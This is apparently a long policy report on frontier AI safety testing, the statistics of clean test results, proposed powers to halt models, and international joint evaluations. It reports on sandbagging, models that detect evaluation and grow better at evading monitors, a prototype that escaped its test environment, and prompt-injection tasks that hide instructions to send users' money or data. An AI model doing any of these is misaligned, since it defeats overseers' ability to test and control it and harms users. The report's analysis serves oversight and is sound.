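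These results can also go out of date without any announcement. SecureBio now regularly runs a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on many models. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

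### What a pass proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a model to do something dangerous, and every attempt fails. How dangerous could the model still be?

Let *p* be the chance that the model does the dangerous thing in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of a clean record over *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We want the value of *p* at which a record this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

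(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

When a test finds no failures, testers can estimate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than one time in 20. A 1% rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses, and popular models are used far more than a million times. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

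Kimi K3 achieved no hijacks in 41 tasks, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 7%. On that evidence alone, it might still succeed with up to one in 14 similar flaws. This limit assumes that the 41 tasks are a random sample of the flaws an attacker would meet, but they all come from one piece of software.

Results with a few successes are uncertain too. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The increase from three to six could easily be luck by itself, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that the first had never finished, which makes a real improvement more likely.

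If a model's true success rate is 10%, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost about $1,700, based on the roughly $85 that AISI paid for a full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why the true risk may be higher

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a fair sample of real use, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

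A model may fail a test because elicitation was weak. If the testers' tools are poor or their token limit is too low, the model will fail for the same reason in every trial, so running more trials won't help. A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that tested ten ways of detecting it. In such a game, one team prepares models that may be hiding something, and another team tries to identify the ones that are. Testers can check for sandbagging by training the model a little on similar tasks. If its score jumps, the model probably had the ability all along.

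Developers also keep changing the model. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, a range designed to test attacks on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show that the model was bad at industrial attacks. Within weeks, a newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts, so a report that had recorded only a safety pass would already have been out of date.

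Tests can be easier or harder than real use. The Last Ones is easier than a real network because nobody is defending it, so a high score may overstate the danger. But a real attacker can help the model when it gets stuck, try new tricks and spend more money, so a low score may understate it. We can't assume these errors cancel out.

The hardest problem is evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the published account of the model's tests, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what it can conclude from its own alignment tests.

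Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of 300 runs, only 12 runs can reveal the misbehavior, and there is a 54% chance that all 12 are clean (0.95¹²). The testers would then report a failure rate below 1%. In real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 5%, or 50,000 failures in a million uses. A clean test record can't rule out this behavior in Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 may be nothing like this example, since a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, or without acting on that conclusion.

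Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. An agent that thinks its targets are fictional may attack them more freely, which may partly explain AISI's incident in July.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Testers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch sandbagging and cheating, and to tell whether the model suspects it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that this evidence is getting weaker. Since May, Taylor and colleagues had been tracking the properties that make monitoring possible as part of AISI's pre-release tests. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, and at evading a monitor that sees only their actions.

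Developers have noticed the same trend. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model outperformed earlier ones but was also better at avoiding monitoring.

AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. The absence of suspicious reasoning was never proof of good behaviour, and testers should now give it less weight than they did a year ago.

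### What imperfect tests are good for

Even if tests can't show that a model is safe, governments have reason to pay for them because they can find flaws. It may take millions of clean trials to show that a failure is rare, but one successful attack shows that it can happen, and the developer can then try to fix it.

Developers often act on test results. When METR found that Anthropic's monitoring system missed the work of subagents, Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. When OpenAI's early tests of Astra could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework, OpenAI did more testing of its safeguards and security controls before release. The UK government says that companies also use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, though it gives few public examples.

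Outside tests are especially useful when they disagree with the developer's. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised limits. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding tool, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Yet Astra behaved worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, and without that test the public would have heard only about the improvement. Both results may be correct, since a model can improve on everyday tasks and get worse in a rarer situation.

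Developers can block the attacks that testers show them, but other flaws remain, and somebody else may find new attacks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that could produce "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

The results are also useful to people who have no influence over the developer. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Hospitals, banks and other likely targets can therefore learn from tests of closed models what anyone may soon be able to download. They can have little time to prepare. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so, though it succeeded only once in ten attempts.

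## Acting on the results: who can delay, restrict or stop a model

The government testing institutes in Britain and the United States have no legal power of their own to delay a model's launch. If testers find, two weeks before a launch, that users can easily get past the model's safeguards against hacking, they can tell the developer and hope that it waits. Legislators in both countries spent much of 2026 arguing about whether some public body should have the power to delay a launch.

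### Five powers, from advice to a halt

The table lists the main options, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Who decides | Threshold | Appeal | If the testers are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer | Anything the testers find worrying | Not needed | The developer launches without the advice |
| Published findings | The developer, under public pressure | A completed test | A chance to correct errors and remove secrets before publication | The findings come out after the model |
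| Release gate with a deadline | The developer, once the test is over, unless the law also lets a regulator block the model | A size or ability that brings the model under the rule | Court review of a decision to block | The law has to choose between launch and further delay |
| Licence | The regulator | A safety standard that the developer must show it has met | Court review of a refusal | The developer waits |
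| Power to halt training or internal use | A minister or regulator | Evidence of serious danger | A quick review after the halt | Work continues until someone orders a halt |

The ranking is only rough, because a licence is the strictest control over a product but does not cover a model that the company never sells. The OpenAI prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, for instance, would not have needed a licence, and only a power over training or internal use could have stopped it.

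Governments will need to advise developers privately whatever other measures they adopt, because testers can then show a developer exactly how an attack works without publishing details that would help criminals. The weakness is that the public never learns whether the developer acted on the advice.

A law that lets officials stop a model, rather than only give advice, needs one threshold for choosing which models to test and another for choosing which to stop. Officials must apply the testing threshold before they have any test results, so it usually depends on training compute or the developer's revenue. Some harmless models will be tested as a result, but this delays their release only by the time a test takes. The threshold for stopping a model should depend on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, since a large model is not necessarily dangerous.

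Appeals have to be quick because developers replace their best models within months. If a company took a year to win in court, its model would be obsolete by then. A small panel with technical advisers would probably serve both sides better than an ordinary court, if it ruled within two or three weeks and the model stayed on hold until then.

### State laws, the EU and the White House Accord

The American states rely mainly on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes a little further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent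 audits of large frontier developers, though only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these requirements makes a developer wait for a government test or gives the state a veto over a release. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

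The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office around the time they release it, but don't need its permission to launch.

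The Commission's main powers apply after a model is launched. It can demand access to the model and evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, Article 93 of the Act lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. But the model stays on sale while the Commission investigates, which could be slow. The Act's powers also concern models on the European market, so they probably would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype.

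The US federal government has mostly asked companies to supervise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

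In early December a White House task force told the companies in the accord to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that they must form internal safety teams by then, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for those standards. An auditor who finds a serious problem will report to the company, and the board will decide what to do. That could change, since the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

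### OpenAI's plan for a test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Commerce Department's testing centre before public release. The centre would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. If the centre missed a statutory deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

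There is a reasonable case for this design. A developer that needs official approval can blame the officials if something goes wrong, whereas under OpenAI's plan it remains fully responsible. The deadline also protects companies from an underfunded agency that can't finish its work. The blueprint does include one real sanction. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, so a company that wanted government customers would have a reason to cooperate even if the centre was late.

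The most careful critique comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, examines what each provision would need in order to work. Khan's main point about the test is that it binds developers only as far as the centre's capacity allows. If the centre lacks the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release, developers can wait for the deadline to pass and go ahead.

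Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and a full evaluation occupies one team for six weeks. Two teams can complete about 17 evaluations a year, so at least three of the 20 models will go on sale without being fully evaluated. More evaluations will miss the deadline if several developers submit at the same time. A third team would raise capacity to 26 and remove most of the problem. The strength of this gate therefore depends on the testing centre's budget, which Congress could cut in any year without changing the law.

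The law could also rely on automated tests, which take only a week or two, when the full evaluation is not finished by the deadline. The developer could release the model at the deadline if those results were unremarkable, but would have to wait for the full evaluation if they crossed a warning line. Most companies would then have a predictable date, and the most worrying models would not be released just because there were too few testers.

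Khan also objects that many of the blueprint's terms have no agreed meaning. It never defines "severe risk", though its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. There is also no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Definitions can take years to settle. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report.

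This matters more because OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws first and the centre took years to develop its methods, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones worked. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests are running.

Publication is also a weaker check than it looks, because the developer would write its own safety framework and report and decide what to leave out as secret. The annual audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, so it would not help if the framework was poor. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone independent settle disputes over redactions. Both measures seem sensible, inexpensive additions to any of these schemes.

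The blueprint would also have companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording would not cover an incident about five weeks later, when an undeployed OpenAI prototype escaped its test environment. Under the blueprint, certified assessors would look at internal deployment from time to time, but they would only supply information.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it proposed a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the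 market than it is now.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for federal law that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who does the testing and how early the government can step in.

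| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Refuse a licence, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, issue emergency halts and limit how fast abilities grow |

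FRONTIER leaves the most to the regulator's judgement. Without binding standards, a developer can't know in advance what would get its model blocked, and the regulator has less to justify its decision with if the developer sues. MONITOR's licence is clearer, because the developer has to make its case before it can sell anything. Hashim and colleagues say the licence would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the administration has gone well beyond the June executive order, which expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

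SAFE is the only one of the three to deal directly with the pace of development. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. The testing centre could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face, for example, a clearer claim against OpenAI.

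Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry that the developers pay. But if all testing depends on one team with one budget, it can all fail at once. Private organisations could share the work, provided that the regulator assigns them to developers and developers can't choose a lenient one.

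SAFE's timetable is a major weakness. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months (2 to the power of 18 ÷ 4.7).

It is also unclear whether any of the bills will pass. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and the other two have none. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

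Still, opinion in Congress has changed considerably. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups had asked Senate leaders not to override such laws. They also wanted binding standards set by the government, and independent evaluation of models before both internal and external deployment.

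### The Commons committee and the government's answer

In Britain the main call for legal powers comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose report *Guardrails for growth* appeared on 18 November. The inquiry had opened in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. MPs put that evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

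The committee found ten critical gaps in the British framework. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Officials lack information because there is no legal right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting and too little protection for whistleblowers. They also lack control because limits on training and internal use are weak, there is no power to restrict or halt deployment, and there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo. Victims have inadequate means of redress.

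These gaps reinforce one another. A minister with the power to halt a model could not have exercised that power during OpenAI's incident in July, because no British rule required the company to report the early signs in May. A right to see the model would not have been enough either, unless Parliament had already decided how much danger was acceptable.

The committee makes recommendations on every gap. In effect, it wants statutory access, enforceable containment rules for training and internal use, and a power to stop deployment. It also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would cover dangers that no specific rule anticipates. It argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe.

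AISI does not seek to mandate anything. This makes sense for a testing body that depends on developers' goodwill, but another organization could have the power to delay, restrict or stop a model. In American aviation, one agency investigates accidents and another regulates airlines, so investigators can ask frank questions without having to decide whether to ground planes. AISI could likewise report its findings to a separate regulator, although companies would still know that the regulator would see them.

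The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so a formal response is not due until January. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The following month, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

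The prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to an answer on 30 November, when he set out four principles before a committee of senior MPs: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. He quoted a letter he had received from AISI the day before, which said the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told him that the principles echoed the report (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

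The agreement is mostly about aims. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and new standards from AISI for international discussion. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He said that people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, but did not say who would intervene or under what law. Britain's powers therefore remain limited to giving private advice and publishing findings.

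A new law would also have limits because, as the committee acknowledges, the most advanced models come mostly from companies headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could bar such a company from selling a model in Britain but could not stop the company from training it. Parliament would have more control over work done in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London.

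### Decisions about open-weight models

If a regulator orders a company to withdraw a closed model, the company can switch it off the same day. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the order would end only the official downloads, so the EU's power to recall a model is almost useless in that case. For open-weight models, officials need a pre-release check that can block publication, or a licensing requirement.

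Open models also need stronger evidence of safety. Suppose a dangerous model does harm at a steady rate, and it takes a month for anyone to notice. If the model is closed, its developer then withdraws it. If it is open, it might do harm for two years, until defences catch up. Releasing the open model by mistake would therefore do 24 times as much harm. If officials would accept a 10% chance of being wrong about the closed model, they should accept only about 0.4% for the open one.

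Testers have to assess the version the developer publishes and what people could turn it into after downloading it. They should also compare the model with those that people can already download. Blocking a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available, and it deprives researchers and small firms of a tool they could inspect and run themselves.

A developer could also release an open-weight model in two stages. It would first offer the model for a few months as an online service, which it could still withdraw, and then publish the weights only if no serious problems had emerged. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so this would let testers learn from real use first. Competitors could overtake the model during those months, which would hurt the developer.

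None of this works on a developer outside the government's jurisdiction. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights, but neither could have made Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay the release. The Commons committee notes that many of the new open-weight models come from China. For those models, a national regulator can restrict domestic use and warn likely targets, but the power to delay a release would require an agreement with the Chinese government.

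### Whether officials can decide well

A common objection to all these powers is that officials know too little and move too slowly to use them, and there is good evidence for this. The American testing centre went through several leaders in 2026. Khan notes that government lacks the developers' methods and talent, and that its own secret expertise on weapons is hard to use without new clearances and data-sharing arrangements. Changing binding rules in the United States also requires public notice and comment, which takes time.

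Even skilled officials would make many mistakes, because dangerous models are rare and tests are imperfect. Suppose two of the 20 frontier models in a year are too dangerous to release, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. On average it would flag 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones. If officials stopped every flagged model, slightly more than half of the models they stopped would be harmless.

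These numbers are a good argument against treating one test as a final verdict, but a weaker one against a short hold. If a flag leads to three weeks of closer testing, the harmless models reach the market three weeks late and most of the dangerous ones stay off it. A licensing body has a harder task because it must decide that a model is safe enough, and current tests can't show that with much confidence.

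Companies are not obviously better than officials at making these decisions. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations too soon in July, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An official could have seen that agents reaching the internet without permission was a reason to stop, even without understanding the model better than OpenAI did. Many of the most important decisions also don't require a better understanding of the model than the company has.

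Officials can also make the developer do much of the work. Regulators of medicines and aircraft require the company to present evidence rather than repeat every experiment themselves. They check the evidence for flaws and withhold approval if they find any. Governments can build their own expertise too, if they fund it. Britain's autumn budget committed another £500 million to a group of programmes that includes frontier AI testing, and OpenAI's blueprint recommends faster hiring and temporary government posts for industry researchers.

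The case is therefore strongest for a narrow power to halt a model when something specific has gone wrong, such as an escape or a failed safeguard test, with a review within days. A pre-release check that can block the most capable models could follow once there are enough testers to meet its deadlines, starting with open-weight releases. Full licensing requires the most from officials, and starting with it would be risky while the American testing centre has no permanent leader.

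## Sharing tests between countries

A handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable models, but people use them almost everywhere. Most governments will never be the first to test a frontier model, and many will never get access to one before its release. They can still warn their hospitals and banks in time if a government that has tested the model tells them what it found.

### What governments can share

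Testing methods are usually the easiest thing to share, because a government can publish its testing software, scoring rules and settings without exposing any company's model. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use it. Methods for getting past safeguards are an exception, because a full description would also give criminals instructions.

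Test sets are more sensitive. Some contain dangerous answers about weapons or hacking, and some states classify theirs. Even a harmless set loses its value once it is public and ends up in developers' training data. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute recommends keeping a large share of the questions private. For dangerous sets, it suggests testers describe how they built and checked the questions and perhaps add invented examples. A partner then has to trust that the real questions are good.

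Results can reveal a company's secrets, or show attackers which model to use and what its safeguards miss. The Canadian institute therefore suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted governments and the developer. Politics can also limit sharing. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the American testing centre to stop publishing its reports.

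Incident reports may name victims and describe unfixed weaknesses. They also embarrass the developer and sometimes its government. A government can share only what it knows, which is often very little until the developer chooses to disclose the incident.

Access to the model is the most sensitive thing to share, and a government usually can't grant it alone because the developer owns the model. The model could be stolen, or an ally's intelligence services might learn of security flaws that they would rather exploit than report.

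This order is approximate, since a detailed attack method can do more harm than a headline score. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with their partners, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

### The International Network

In November 2024, government institutes set up the main network for this kind of cooperation. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

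After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed a change of mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The Network now concentrates on how to measure AI well, and Britain is its coordinator for 2026.

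In San Diego, the members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report how they elicited a model's abilities, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* acknowledges that they did not settle what evaluators should keep secret.

The Network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they had just completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its most useful rule is that evaluators comparing models should always score the answers in the same way, but may prompt each model differently if they want to see the best it can do. The guidance does not cover tests of agents and safeguards, uplift studies or the interpretation of results, the subjects on which governments most need to agree. The members plan to work on agents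 next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The members have also tested models together three times. In a pilot in November 2024, they ran one model on both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's testing platform, to see how differences in method affected the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' account at the time. In February 2025, they examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led this second exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third exercise was in July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026) looked for a later one and found none.

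### The third joint exercise

The third exercise was about AI agents and had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The members wanted to improve their methods more than to rank models, so they did not name the models they tested.

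| Member | Fraud and leaks | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led this part, ran the main tests and wrote the scoring guides | No reported role |
| United Kingdom | No reported role | Led this part and ran tests |
| EU | No reported role | Ran tests and analysed them |
| Australia | Checked the English scores, translated and scored | Ran tests and analysed them |
| France | Supplied tasks, translated, scored and ran its own variation | No reported role |
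| South Korea | Checked the English scores, translated, scored and ran its own variations | Analysed results |
| Kenya | Wrote new tasks, translated and scored | Analysed results |
| Canada | Translated and scored | Analysed results |
| Japan | Checked the English scores, translated and scored | No reported role |
| United States | Did not take part | Did not take part, though the others used its published code |

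In the first part, Singapore gave 156 tasks to two agents, a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one. The agents did the tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send someone the user's money or private data. In a third group, the agent could cause harm by being careless, for example by posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

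People who knew each language then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. On average, the larger model passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent could also fail a harmless task if it refused the task or couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

The larger model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. With 156 tasks, a rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole range. But different people translated and scored each language, and some translations broke the tools, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model.

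The members also used two other models to score the agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, these models disagreed with the human scorers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were usually more lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country that accepted automatic scores from abroad could therefore get a falsely reassuring result in its own language.

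France and South Korea each changed part of the test. France noticed that the scoring prompt asked the judge to work out whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew. It wrote a prompt without that question and tried it on a model it hosted itself. South Korea varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on the larger model's safety. It also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones generally passed more often, but one did worse than its smaller version on fraud, possibly because the judge had mislabelled some failures.

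For the hacking part, the British, EU and Australian teams ran two open-weight models on two public task sets, one with 40 tasks and the other with 79. They first used identical settings to check that their systems matched, and then each team varied a different factor. The choice of task set affected success more than anything else. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature reduced the success of one model, which the report calls Model E, but left the other, Model F, largely unaffected. AISI's online summary mistakenly swaps the two models' temperature results.

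Adan and colleagues studied who controlled the work in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks to the third exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored them by its own rules. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

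Dividing the work this way saves money, and a small institute gains little by repeating everything Singapore does. But an institute that has only translated and scored other people's tests will struggle to check a developer's claims by itself. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Running even a small part would give staff the practice they need.

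### The dispute over Britain's early access

The joint exercises didn't require any government to show an ally an unreleased American model. Britain and the United States had a separate arrangement for that, which broke down for a time in September 2026.

The US government had already blocked Anthropic earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, it said that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

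Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the day Donald Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations in New York. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

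A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would be consistent with that policy if the American agencies had tested the model first.

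On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. A Reuters story in the Straits Times relied on the Telegraph's report, and neither the administration nor the companies had immediately responded to Reuters' questions.

The American concern was reasonable. If a new model can find flaws in government networks, officials will want to fix them before more people can use it. A short head start for the developer's own government would do Britain little harm. But the request as reported had no end date, so AISI could not plan around it.

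Testing in sequence also takes longer than a company is likely to wait. The American framework for cyber tests gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get access, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as one. If AISI did qualify and needed 20 working days (about four weeks), testing in sequence would take up to about 58 days, compared with 30 if both governments tested at once. A developer in a hurry would probably launch before the British tests had finished. The two governments would do better to test together from the first day, as they did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

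Britain needed permission from both the company and the company's government. A British law on access would help it get the company's permission, but could not make an American company break an American export rule. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has an American parent company.

Most other countries have less to bargain with than Britain. Britain's AISI is well funded and good at finding flaws, so American companies and agencies gain from working with it. An institute that offers nothing in return could lose its access and have no way to get it back. Its country may benefit more from a written promise to share test results than from hoping for access to the model.

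### What Norway and China have agreed to

Britain and Norway, which is not a member of the Network, signed a statement of intent on 12 November 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers committed only to "explore" cooperation between AISI and AI Norway, a national hub for responsible AI, as far as the two countries' laws, policies and resources allow. The two bodies would share good practice on security and testing and exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and it doesn't promise Norway any particular test result or access to a model.

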